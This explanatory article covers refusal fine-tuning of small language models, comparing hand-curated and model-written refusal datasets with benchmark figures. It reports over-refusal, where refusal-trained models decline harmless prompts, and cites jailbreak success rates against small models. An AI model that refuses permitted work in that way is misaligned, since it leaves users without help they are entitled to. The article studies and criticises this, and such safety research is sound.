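# Hand-curated and model-written refusal examples for the safety fine-tuning of small language models

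## What refusal fine-tuning is and what "gold" means

Refusal fine-tuning is further training that teaches a language model to decline harmful requests. A developer starts with a model that already writes fluent text, collects harmful requests, pairs each with a good refusal, and trains the model on the pairs until it gives similar refusals to harmful requests that were not in the training data. Developers use the method on models of every size. It is easy to use on small language models, which have up to about 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), because the training needs only one or a few chips.

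People write, edit or select hand-curated refusals one by one against a stated policy. A language model generates model-written refusals, often a frontier model (one of the strongest available at the time), which most developers reach through a paid interface. Practitioners call both kinds "gold", meaning that they treat the responses as correct. What a small model learns from a gold refusal depends on how the training works.

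### The training loss

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Supervised fine-tuning changes the parameters so that the tokens of the target response become more probable. For a request $x$ and a target response $y$ of $T$ tokens, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

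where $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the target tokens that come before token $t$. Training lowers this sum over all the pairs in the dataset. Take a target of three tokens to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. With natural logarithms the loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, or about 1.02. If training lifts all three probabilities to 0.95, the loss falls to about 0.15.

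The formula has no term for harm, policy or the author of the response. It rewards the exact words of the target, so it penalizes an equally good refusal that is worded differently, and it gives each token of a stock apology the same weight as each token of the explanation after it. Safety datasets often open each response with the same boilerplate sentence, and *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) hypothesizes that training links this sentence to the wording of harmful prompts as well as to their intent. A harmless prompt with similar wording, such as a question about how to kill a stalled computer process, may then trigger the same sentence.

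### LoRA

Full fine-tuning updates every parameter. Many developers of small models prefer low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheaper method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. A model consists largely of weight matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix $W$ and trains a small addition to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The developer picks a small rank $r$, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the addition. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while at rank 8, $A$ and $B$ together hold 65,536. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. After training, the developer can add the scaled product $BA$ into $W$, and the finished model runs as fast as before.

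LoRA seems to lose little compared with full fine-tuning on datasets of the usual size. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium instruction datasets. It fell behind when the data exceeded the capacity of the added matrices and, in some settings, when training used large batches, even on a small dataset. Even at rank 1, LoRA adds about 3 million parameters to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The experiments measured loss and did not count refusals.

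In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three reasoning models of 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters on harmful requests with refusals as targets. Full fine-tuning made the models safer but worse at mathematics, science and code. LoRA made them about as safe as full fine-tuning did and preserved most of their reasoning ability. In a test on the 14-billion-parameter model, rank 1 was enough. But LoRA's advantage disappeared when they safety-tuned an ordinary instruction-following model, which is what most small deployed models are, and they did not test the models against disguised attacks.

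### Block rate, attack success rate and false refusal

Three measures recur in this field. The block rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model declines or answers without harmful content. The attack success rate is the share of those requests that get a harmful answer. *Behind the Tip of Efficiency* (Yi, Cong and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the number of successful attack prompts divided by the total number of attack prompts. A false refusal is a refusal of a harmless request, often one that merely sounds dangerous. The table gives invented results for four models, each tested on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

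| Model | Harmful: declined | Harmful: other safe output | Harmful: harmful answer | Block rate | Attack success rate | False refusals on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45 | 5 | 50 | 50% | 50% | 3% |
| After fine-tuning | 85 | 7 | 8 | 92% | 8% | 9% |
| Refuses everything | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Writes only gibberish | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

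A model that refuses everything has a perfect block rate but is useless, so the false refusal rate must be measured too. A model that outputs gibberish passes both tests, so a third test must check whether the model can still do ordinary tasks.

Real models do produce answers like the one in the gibberish row. In tests by Yi and colleagues, TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 63.8% of plainly worded harmful requests on average, but to only 8.9% when an attack spelled out the dangerous word in a picture made of keyboard characters. The rate was lower because the model could not read the picture and often produced meaningless phrases, which count as harmless.

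Block rate and attack success rate add up to 100% only under the definitions above. Some researchers count only explicit refusals as blocks, which would give the fine-tuned model in the table a block rate of 85% instead of 92%. The results also depend on the scoring tool. Yi and colleagues found that matching responses against set phrases inflated attack success, because it counted off-topic output as successful attacks. They switched to Llama-Guard-3-8B, a language model that labels text as safe or unsafe, though such models also make errors.

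### Why small models are a special case

Many small models are not very safe to begin with. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025), Wang, He and colleagues tested 59 models, from 135 million to 5 billion parameters, on 70 harmful questions. They asked the questions directly and as jailbreaks, which are prompts rewritten or extended to get past a model's refusals. Of the models, 37.3% gave harmful answers to more than half of the direct questions, and 61.0% had an average attack success rate above 40% across all the methods.

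Size alone explains little of this. Within the range they tested, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation between parameter count and average attack success (a rank correlation of +0.11, not statistically significant). Some comparisons within a model family do favour the larger model. For example, two StableLM chat models with 1.6 billion parameters answered 75.7% and 61.4% of the direct questions harmfully, against 18.6% for one with 12 billion. But Yi and colleagues measured only 1.3% on direct requests for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is barely larger than TinyLlama (63.8%). Training history is the likelier cause, although public models differ in too many ways to be sure. Anyone who fine-tunes a small model should therefore measure its block rate first, because the same refusal examples can improve one model far more than another of equal size.

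A small model also tends to have fewer safeguards around it. A company that serves a large model from its own data centre can run other models to screen requests and answers, but a phone or a car has little memory to spare for them. Compact filters exist, and Wang and colleagues tried Llama Guard 3-1B, which has a billion parameters. It roughly halved the success rate of most attacks but lowered the rate for one adaptive attack by only 2%. Such a device therefore relies heavily on the model's own refusals.

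Shi, Wang and colleagues argue in *EASE* (AAAI 2026) that refusal training is especially awkward for small models because they have so little general ability to lose. As a baseline for their own method, they trained three small models to refuse directly. The table shows some of the results. WildJailbreak contains disguised attacks, and WildChat contains malicious requests from real conversations. HellaSwag tests common sense, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

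| Model | WildJailbreak, attack success | WildChat, attack success | HellaSwag, accuracy | GSM8K, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 42.79% → 23.26% | 32.16% → 17.30% | 60.28% → 58.29% | 63.84% → 63.00% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.70% → 18.50% | 29.19% → 19.46% | 70.20% → 68.30% | 75.97% → 74.22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.50% → 12.73% | 40.27% → 26.12% | 66.70% → 63.21% | 70.19% → 66.22% |

Refusal training improved safety greatly, but the Llama model still answered about a quarter of the WildChat requests harmfully afterwards. The same model also lost almost four points in mathematics. It is hard to tell whether limited capacity is the reason, because the smallest model lost the least in mathematics and the comparison includes no large model. Some of the loss may come from the mix of examples, since the refusal-training set, as Shi and colleagues describe it, contained only harmful requests,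 whereas their own method also trained on 1,750 ordinary tasks. None of their general tests measures false refusals.

### Refusal before fine-tuning

Language models can refuse some harmful instructions even before fine-tuning. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models, which had learned to continue text but had not yet gone through chat training. They counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a typical refusal phrase. The base models refused 48% of the harmful instructions on average, and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused 3% of harmless instructions.

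The researchers then averaged a model's internal activations over harmful instructions and over harmless ones, and took the difference as a "refusal direction". Adding this direction to the activations made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. Removing it nearly eliminated refusal in two of them, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, so chat training appears to strengthen a mechanism they already had. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, also refused about half of the requests, but removing the direction did not stop these refusals. Its chat training seems to have created a partly new mechanism.

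The exact rates deserve little weight. Kissane and colleagues warn that small edits to the prompt can change them considerably, and later figures vary by model. On another set of harmful requests, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured 48.04% for Llama-3-8B, 35.15% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 15.63% for Mistral-7B in *SafeEvo*. A base model may also have seen refusals in pretraining, because web text since late 2022 contains chatbot refusals and some researchers now add refusals on purpose. *Safety Pretraining*, for example, includes synthetic refusals with moral reasons in the first stage of training. LLaMA 1's web data predates ChatGPT, so copied chatbot output cannot explain its refusals.

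If fine-tuning partly amplifies a habit the model already has, that would help explain why small datasets can be effective. Xue and Mirzasoleiman cite a 2023 result by Bianchi and colleagues that a few hundred safety examples, mixed into ordinary instruction data, improve safety. The superficial alignment hypothesis, which *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) builds on, makes the broader claim that alignment training mostly changes the format a model uses with its users. This claim goes beyond the evidence. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that the studies are consistent with refusal changing more readily than knowledge, but do not establish that training affects only style.

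Amplification can also cause over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters on refusals, and early in training the model began to refuse benign prompts too. According to the paper, this happens because an update that makes the model more likely to refuse one harmful prompt also makes it more likely to refuse prompts it represents similarly, some of which are harmless.

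### Two uses of "gold" and two questions about it

In training, the gold refusal is the $y$ in the loss function, and the model learns to reproduce it. A gold response can also be a reference for scoring, which a person or a program compares with the model's output without updating the model's parameters. Many safety tests have no reference text. Their gold item is only a label marking the prompt as one to refuse, and a judge decides whether the output counts as a refusal.

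Using the same source to shape both the training data and the evaluation can bias the results. Suppose a frontier model writes the training targets for one small model, people write them for another, and both are scored on how closely their refusals match the frontier model's. The first small model has an advantage in wording that is unrelated to safety. Shi and colleagues' work has a milder form of this problem. They used Llama-Guard-3-8B both to filter harmful answers out of the training data and to measure attack success. If it fails to detect a type of harm, answers of that type could remain in the training data and go uncounted in the results.

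The usual labels for refusal examples blur the distinction between who wrote a refusal and who checked it. "Model-written" covers everything a language model produced, filtered or not. "Hand-curated" covers refusals that people wrote and those they only edited or selected, so a refusal that a frontier model drafts and a specialist corrects line by line fits both labels. Shi and colleagues used one model to write the answers and another to check them. A study that compares carefully edited human refusals with raw model output changes both the author and the checking, so separating their effects requires an experiment that varies each independently.

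Checking training examples does not necessarily make up for a weak author. Shi and colleagues also tried a 7-billion-parameter teacher (the model that writes the training responses), which sometimes gave harmful answers. Even after they filtered those out, the student learned markedly less than it did from a 14-billion-parameter teacher. The responses included a chain of safety reasoning before the final answer, but the researchers filtered only for harmful final answers, so poor reasoning could pass.

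## Writing and checking refusals by hand

A team that curates refusals by hand starts with a written policy. It then collects prompts, drafts and reviews the responses, settles disagreements, removes duplicates and records its reasons. Published projects vary in how many of these steps they follow and in how much of the writing people do.

### The procedure

The policy sets out which requests the model should decline and what a good refusal contains. General rules are not enough, because careful people read them differently. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, give the example of a ban on "offensive language", which leaves open whether quoting such language in a lesson breaks the rule. A usable policy therefore needs cases on both sides of each line. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *AFRIGUARD*, a safety dataset in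 English and ten African languages, wrote guidelines of this kind for ten categories of risk. Under criminal activity, a question about the laws on khat farming in Ethiopia is safe, while a question about how to smuggle khat across borders is unsafe. (Khat is a leaf that people chew as a stimulant.)

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models of that name, describes how the company told its writers to structure their responses. They were to address any immediate danger first, then explain the risks of the request, and then add safe information if they could.

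Prompts can come from existing datasets, from users, or from red teamers, people paid to attack a model. Meta's writers combined a risk category, such as theft or medical advice, with a style of attack, such as role play, a false premise or deliberate misspelling. Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, had red teamers write 91.5% of the prompts for one evaluation set from scratch, with no particular model in mind. Someone who had not written the prompts then selected among them.

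Random sampling tends to select easy prompts. To find hard ones, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, trained a group of classifiers on part of an existing safety dataset, ran them on the rest, and kept the prompts that the classifiers gave a 35% to 65% probability of harm. Of these, 70.1% were disguised attacks. A dataset also needs harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones. Azime and colleagues used two safe and two unsafe prompts for each scenario, so that the intent changes while the setting stays the same.

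One person writes or edits the response, and another checks it against the policy. Meta's reviewers could approve a response, correct small faults, or reject it with an explanation. Meta also screened its writers with four tests. One had 42 questions, mostly on sensitive topics and ranking answers, and candidates had to match Meta's judgement on 80% of them.

When the writer and reviewer disagree, the team needs to know why. Oesterling and colleagues distinguish three causes. An annotator may have misunderstood the task, for example by judging the user's prompt instead of the model's response, and need training. The policy may be ambiguous and need rewriting. Or people may hold different views of what counts as harm, which rewording the policy won't settle, so the team has to decide openly how to treat the minority view. A majority vote doesn't show which cause applies. Azime and colleagues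 instead discussed disputed scenarios with their annotators. Some scenarios looked implausible to native speakers only because the events were rare, and the researchers found news articles and Facebook posts that supported them.

A program can look for duplicates by converting each prompt into a list of numbers and flagging pairs with similar lists, but it will often also flag a harmful prompt and its harmless neighbour. A person should check the flagged pairs, or the filter will delete the examples that teach the model to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The team should also check for duplicates between its training prompts and its test prompts. Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *PsychoSafe*, found 37 of the 440 basic prompts of a public refusal benchmark in their own training data and excluded them from the test.

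The last step is to record the reasons for each response. Long explanations take a long time to write, and Oesterling and colleagues warn that people often cannot report accurately how they reached a decision. A short note written along with the response is more practical. It can name the policy rule and state the user's likely intent in one sentence, as Ferrao and colleagues asked their annotators to do.

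### One prompt from draft to finished refusal

Suppose a developer is preparing a small model for a farming app in Ethiopia, where growing khat is legal, and takes this question from the AfriGuard guidelines: "How to smuggle khat across borders?" The responses and review in this example are invented.

The first writer drafts, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with questions about khat or other drugs." The reviewer rejects this because it refuses all questions about khat, while the policy only rules out help with smuggling. Farmers will ask the app about khat every day, and if the training set contains many such responses, the model may learn to refuse whenever the word appears. The draft also gives the user no reason for the refusal and no lawful alternative.

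In the second draft, the writer declines to help with smuggling khat, mentions the risk of arrest, and lists the countries that allow imports. The writer wants to keep the list because it is useful. The reviewer objects that import laws change and that a small model may get the list wrong. The policy has no rule on legal facts that can go out of date, so they add one and cut the list. The finished refusal reads: "I can't help with smuggling khat. Many countries ban it, and people who carry it in can be arrested. If you want to export it legally, I can explain which permits to ask about."

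The record then holds both rejected drafts, the smuggling rule, the new rule on legal facts, the names of the writer and reviewer, and the policy version. The team also adds the question about khat farming laws to the training set, with an ordinary helpful answer.

### Handwritten demonstrations in 2023

For each safety example, Meta's annotators wrote a prompt that might make the model misbehave, then the response it should have given. After only a few thousand examples, Meta switched from this method to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's responses and a second model learns to predict their choices. Meta switched partly because the model's safe responses were already often more detailed than the average annotator's.

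Meta's researchers also compared human and model writing in 180 examples and found that samples from the fine-tuned model were often competitive with the handwritten ones. Their paper suggests that supervised data "may no longer be the gold standard". The finding is limited as evidence about refusals, because the examples came from the fine-tuning data in general, which covered everything from poems to safety. Meta gives no figure for how often the model matched the writers. The model had also learned from human demonstrations, so the comparison cannot show that Meta could have done without them.

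Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, used far fewer safety examples. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 prompts and responses, including 13 toxic or malicious prompts for which they wrote responses that partly or fully declined and explained why. The model then responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit. With only ten malicious prompts, the true rate of safe responses to such prompts could plausibly be between about 26% and 88%. Without a comparison model trained on only the other 987 examples, we cannot tell how much the 13 refusals contributed.

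The models from both projects are now old. LIMA's was far larger than a small model, but the Llama 2 family included one with 7 billion parameters.

### Recent projects mix human and model work

Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (December 1, 2026) describes safety training for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an open model from NVIDIA. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts that Scale's red team had built. Scale measured the effect on its own benchmark, FORTRESS, which has 500 dangerous prompts and 500 harmless look-alikes. It gives a risk score and an over-refusal score, and lower is better on both. This stage alone cut the risk score from 25.8 to 20.8 without adding refusals.

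Later stages used tasks and reasoning examples generated by open-weight models, together with direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses. They lowered the risk score to 15.3, but the over-refusal score ended at 12.5%, up from 8.0% before training. All these figures are for the model with its reasoning mode switched on. Supervised training produced almost half of the improvement, with no visible increase in false refusals. This result can't be credited to human writing, because the later stages changed the training method as well as the data and started from a safer model.

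Scale's result calls for caution for other reasons too. Scale says who built the prompts but not who wrote the responses, so the refusals may be human-written, model-written or a mixture. The model's full name includes 30B-A3B, which conventionally means 30 billion parameters with about 3 billion active for each token, so it is well above the limit for a small model. The company also has a commercial interest in the result, since it says in *Scale's role in building a safer internet* that it supplies customers with evaluation and alignment data.

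AfriGuard, from October 2026, offers evidence on small models. The frontier model Grok 3 wrote the dataset's scenarios, prompts and refusals in English, and Google's translation service translated them. A team of 30 native speakers under ten language coordinators labelled the prompts as safe or unsafe, corrected the translations, and checked that each translated response still declined or helped as intended. The researchers divided the work this way partly to limit people's exposure to disturbing material.

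Azime and colleagues fine-tuned several models on prompts paired with these responses. A frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored their outputs from 0 to 100 for safety, cultural understanding and language quality. The table shows the scores for two of the models on prompts in the African languages.

| Model | Safety | Cultural understanding | Language quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | 50.5 → 73.9 | 58.2 → 47.8 | 39.4 → 55.0 |
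| Tiny Aya Earth | 50.3 → 68.7 | 44.0 → 43.8 | 35.3 → 47.3 |

The safety scores also reward helpful answers to harmless prompts and penalize responses that are harmless only because they make no sense, so they are not block rates, and part of the gain may come from better language. The 4-billion-parameter model's cultural understanding score fell ten points, even though the dataset was built around local context. When the researchers changed the training format so that the same model stated a safety label and a risk category before its response, its safety score fell to 38.5, whereas Tiny Aya Earth still improved, to 66.4.

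None of these results isolates the value of human review, because the researchers trained on 46,306 examples, including a synthetic extension that no one had annotated. The checked training set has about 9,600 prompts, each in English and one African language, so it can account for at most 42% of the total.

### What hand curation does well

The clearest advantage of writing refusals by hand is that they can fit a local policy. A person who knows the app, its users and the law can decide that khat farming is an ordinary subject and khat smuggling is not. A general-purpose model can apply such a rule, but someone has to notice that it is needed. Local reviewers also catch mistaken assumptions about a place. When Azime and colleagues had native speakers rate the model-written scenarios, the speakers judged them plausible in 84.8% of ratings for the Wolof set, which concerned Senegal, and in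 at least 98.9% for every other language.

People are also useful on hard cases, but they can make mistakes. On the difficult prompts that Ferrao and colleagues selected, the new human labels matched the dataset's original labels only 72% of the time. The annotators also agreed only moderately with each other, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If two people each call half of the prompts harmful, that kappa means they agree on about 78% of all the prompts.

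AfriGuard's annotators reached an average kappa of 0.985 on the same kind of label, but they saw few borderline prompts because Grok 3 was instructed to write prompts that were either benign or highly dangerous. Annotators in languages with low agreement also reviewed their labels before the final count. The high kappa therefore doesn't show that they were better judges, and a very high kappa can be a sign that a dataset contains too few hard cases.

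The third advantage of hand curation is that decisions can be traced, but only if the team records them. If a deployed model refuses a legitimate question about khat, the developer can look up the examples that mention khat, see which rule the writer applied in each, and correct either the rule or the response. A team can also keep such records for model-written refusals, but in hand curation the person who made the decision can fill them in.

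### How it fails, and how the failures show in the data

Handwritten sets are usually small, and teams are tempted to reuse each response for many prompts. Barmina and colleagues wrote 14 supportive refusals for five sensitive subjects, including suicide and violence, had an expert in psychology review them, and reused them across 8,019 prompts, or about 573 prompts per refusal. A 27-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on most of this data, with reasoning steps added by another model, refused nearly every test prompt on these subjects. But its responses became less relevant to the user's request, and it sometimes treated victims or witnesses as perpetrators.

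On XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts that sound dangerous and unsafe prompts with similar wording, the model's refusal rate on the unsafe prompts fell from 59.0% to 17.0%. Barmina and colleagues suggest that the model treated the unsafe prompts as outside the subjects it had learned. That explanation doesn't fit well with their result on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark with 44 categories of risk, where the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled fell from 17.1% to zero. The two tests used different judges, which may explain some of the conflict. A developer can spot the underlying lack of variety in the data before training by counting the distinct responses and the examples in each risk category.

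A single author's habits are harder to notice because each response looks fine by itself, but they show up in a count of repeated first and last sentences across the whole set. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), 65.2% of the responses in one part of the training data closed with a line expressing hope that the answer helps. The model trained on this data ended 20.0% of its safe answers to jailbreak prompts the same way, while models trained without that part never did. The loss doesn't depend on who wrote a response, so a person's verbal tic should carry over just as a model's does. Some uniformity is useful, however. Zhou and colleagues deliberately kept one tone in their handwritten answers because a consistent format had improved the model in early trials.

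An author's assumptions can affect the test as well as the training set. Zhou and colleagues split into two groups, one to write training prompts and the other to write test prompts, but the groups had talked beforehand, and the researchers admit that shared assumptions are visible in the data. A test written by close colleagues may therefore miss the same cases as the training set.

Using several writers adds variety, but their work also becomes less consistent. Meta found that even skilled annotators wrote very differently from one another and that the model learned the poor responses along with the good ones. Data from different suppliers also led to markedly different models. Signs of inconsistency include opposite decisions on near-identical prompts and one writer declining far more often than the rest. To catch these problems early, a team can give every writer the same few prompts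 each month and compare the results.

A rule for doubtful cases can bias all the writers in the same direction, and comparing their work will not reveal this bias. The AfriGuard guidelines required annotators to label a prompt unsafe when they were unsure. Applied to refusal data, that rule would make a refusal the target response for every ambiguous prompt, so the model may learn to refuse harmless requests.

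Finally, handwritten refusals have to be revised when policies change, and *Refusal Tokens* (2024) notes that the criteria for refusing are constantly evolving. If a refusal takes ten minutes to write and five to review, 1,000 of them take 250 hours. A new rule on legal facts might affect 80 of those, which would take 20 hours to redo if records show which ones they are. Without records, someone has to reread the whole set. If a team doesn't revise the affected examples, the model trains on a mix of old and new decisions that contradict each other. These conflicts are easy to find if each example is labeled with its policy version, because similar prompts will have different outcomes before and after the change. Rule-based rewards, which score a model's own responses against written rules, avoid some of this rewriting.

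## Having a frontier model write the refusals

At the pace assumed above, writing and reviewing 2,000 refusals by hand would take 500 hours. A frontier model can draft them within a day, so people only have to write the policy and check the results. Developers have worked this way for years. Bianchi and colleagues, for example, used GPT-3.5-turbo to generate the responses for *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023). Newer pipelines also give the writing model the policy, and some discard most of what it produces.

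### From prompt to training pair

The developer first collects harmful prompts from public datasets or has a model generate them. In the first stage of IBM's *Safety Refusal*, a published five-stage recipe, a model writes new harmful requests based on a few seed examples. A program then drops any request too similar to an earlier one. It measures similarity with ROUGE-L, a score based on the words two texts share in the same order, and uses a cut-off of 0.7. In the third stage, IBM's safety classifier, Granite Guardian, checks each remaining request against the policy and keeps only those that clearly break it.

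Next, the writing model receives the request and the relevant part of the policy, which lists what a reply may and may not contain. For software exploits, the reply must leave out attack code, but it may decline politely and give general advice such as changing passwords often. Finally, Granite Guardian checks the reply and removes it if it contains harmful content. In one finished pair, the request is for a fake bank email, and the reply is an apology and a sentence on why phishing is illegal and harmful. The training file holds only the request and the reply, and a fuller file also keeps the risk category and the policy version.

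The policy text has to be removed from the prompt before training because the small model usually won't have it when deployed. The teacher samples a response $y$ to a request $x$ from $p_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid \text{policy}, x)$, and training then raises $p_{\text{student}}(y \mid x)$. The student learns to respond as if the policy were in its prompt, without the memory and time needed to process it at every request. Researchers call this context distillation. Replies that mention "the policy above" should be filtered out, or the student will learn to cite text that isn't in its prompt.

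IBM's recipe lacks a step in which people read a sample of the data, and its third stage deliberately removes borderline requests, leaving only requests that call for a refusal. IBM also reports no results from training on the output, and the model that does the writing in its example has only 3 billion parameters. The recipe is useful as a plan, but it isn't evidence that the data works.

### One prompt with and without the policy

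Without a policy, a frontier model might answer the farming app's khat question, "How to smuggle khat across borders?", with a refusal like this invented one, "I can't help with that. Khat is a controlled stimulant, and if you're struggling with drug use, a doctor can support you."

Now the developer adds the app's policy to the prompt, including its rules on smuggling and on legal facts that can go out of date. The reply becomes: "I can't help with smuggling khat. If you grow it and want to export it, I can explain which permits to ask your trade office about."

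A safety classifier would pass both refusals, but the first would teach the small model to treat khat as a drug problem, even though the app is for people who grow it.

Some models may refuse a harmful request only when they are given a safety policy with it. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a request for a deceptive email to steal banking details. A reasoning model that is given no policy writes the email. DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model, receives a privacy policy along with the request, identifies the rule that the request breaks, and declines.

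### Keeping 1,000 examples out of 530,000 prompts

STAR-1 is a safety dataset built on that method. Wang and colleagues collected 529,816 harmful prompts from 18 sources and removed duplicates, leaving 40,961. GPT-4o sorted these into eight risk categories, each with its own written policy. DeepSeek-R1 was then given each prompt along with the relevant policy, and wrote a reasoning trace (the text a reasoning model produces before its answer) and a final answer.

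GPT-4o gave each result three scores from 0 to 10, for safety, for applying only the relevant rules, and for sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples, or 6%, got full marks on all three. To thin out the most common kinds of examples, the researchers multiplied, for each one, the share of examples from the same source by the share in the same category. They removed the example with the highest product and repeated this until 1,000 remained.

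They fine-tuned five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on the result. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took 45 minutes on eight A5000 graphics cards. The table compares STAR-1 with 1,000 lower-scoring examples and with SafeChain, an earlier dataset whose responses contain reasoning but don't cite a policy. The block rate is the share of responses that Llama Guard labelled safe, averaged over four sets of harmful prompts. The reasoning score is the average of five tests of mathematics, code and knowledge.

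| Training data | 1.5B model, block rate | 1.5B model, reasoning | 7B model, block rate | 7B model, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 44.2% | 45.4% | 60.4% |
| SafeChain, 40,000 examples | 71.3% | 40.0% | 70.6% | 59.7% |
| STAR-1, medium scores, 1,000 examples | 76.0% | 41.6% | 83.9% | 57.7% |
| STAR-1, top scores, 1,000 examples | 90.3% | 43.0% | 93.3% | 57.4% |

Strict selection seems to have helped, since training on the top-scoring examples worked better than training on the medium-scoring ones or on a set forty times as large. But the two STAR-1 sets also contain different prompts, so better responses may not be the only cause. GPT-4o selected the data and Llama Guard tested the models, which avoids the problem in Shi and colleagues' work, where one classifier did both.

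Most developers should probably expect smaller gains, because these reasoning models were unusually unsafe before this training. An ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter chat model from the same family already blocked 81.6%. Training it on STAR-1 raised this to 94.1%, or to 94.9% when Wang and colleagues removed the reasoning traces. An 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model reached 97.7% when trained on the answers alone, compared with 91.4% when the reasoning was included. A developer with an ordinary chat model should probably train on the answers alone.

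Training on STAR-1 also made models refuse harmless prompts. To counter this, GPT-4o rewrote the 1,000 harmful requests as harmless ones with a similar structure, DeepSeek-R1 answered them, and 915 examples remained after filtering. Adding these to the training data raised the share of test prompts that two models answered when they should have from 68.9% to 78.1%, but lowered their block rate from 94.0% to 90.3%.

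### Adding harmless prompts that look harmful

A simple rewrite of a harmful prompt may be too easy to teach a model much. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses competing models to produce harder prompts. One model, prompted with people, places and ideas taken from real toxic prompts, writes a request that sounds dangerous but isn't. A second judges whether the request is safe, and the first uses its comments to make the next version more deceptive. Four other models then try to answer the request, and the pipeline keeps it only if at least one refuses and a final judge agrees that the request is harmless.

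After removing near-duplicates and balancing 44 categories, the researchers had about 15,000 training prompts and 1,100 test prompts. They had human annotators check the test prompts and used automatic checks for the training prompts.

A strong model wrote the responses, and Zhang and colleagues recommend Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a comparable model. Its instructions were to distinguish the safe and unsafe readings of a request, answer the safe one fully, warn about the unsafe one, and close with a short summary. Many of its responses are boundary responses, which are safe but discuss the sensitive subject instead of just declining.

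The researchers trained five base models on a mix of 1,300 of these pairs and 12,000 general ones, and compared them with models trained only on general data. The table shows how the results of the models trained on the mix differ from those of the models trained only on general data.

| Model | Harmful prompts blocked (SORRY-Bench) | Harmless prompts answered (FalseReject test) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4% → 92.9% | 70.1% → 95.6% |
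| Llama-3.2-1B | 94.4% → 94.0% | 66.4% → 97.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 94.0% → 96.2% | 69.6% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.8% → 94.7% | 65.5% → 99.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 94.7% → 95.6% | 57.4% → 98.8% |

False refusals nearly disappeared with almost no loss of safety, even in a model with half a billion parameters. But the test prompts came from the same pipeline as the training prompts. On the hard set of OR-Bench, a separate collection of harmless prompts, Llama-3-8B improved only from 44.6% to 64.7%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model recommended for writing the refusals, also did the scoring, so it may have been judging responses in its own style. Its labels matched the majority of nine human annotators on 92.5% of 500 outputs, though.

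Llama-3-8B trained only on general reasoning data blocked 32.9% of the harmful SORRY-Bench requests. Adding the version of FalseReject with reasoning traces raised this to 97.8%, which was unexpected because the dataset's prompts were all supposed to be harmless. The model presumably learned to separate safe from unsafe readings of a prompt and applied this to requests with no safe reading.

### When the target is a safe answer

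OpenAI uses policy-conditioned data for a similar purpose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., August 2025) describes the training behind GPT-5. In the first stage, the researchers add the relevant safety policy to a prompt and tell a reasoning model to consult it before answering. They record the reasoning and the answer, and a judge model with access to the policy filters out unsafe answers. They then pair the recorded output with the original prompt, without the policy, to form a training example.

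The instructions, unlike those of a refusal pipeline, let the writing model answer directly, give general guidance that leaves out dangerous detail, or decline with a reason and an alternative. Yuan and colleagues argue that a model that can only answer or refuse depends too much on how a user words the request. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the question read like an engineering problem, but refused a more suspiciously worded request for the same information. A target based on what the output may contain treats both wordings alike and allows a general answer where it would do no harm. Under the new policy, for example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but it should still refuse if the user states an intent to do harm.

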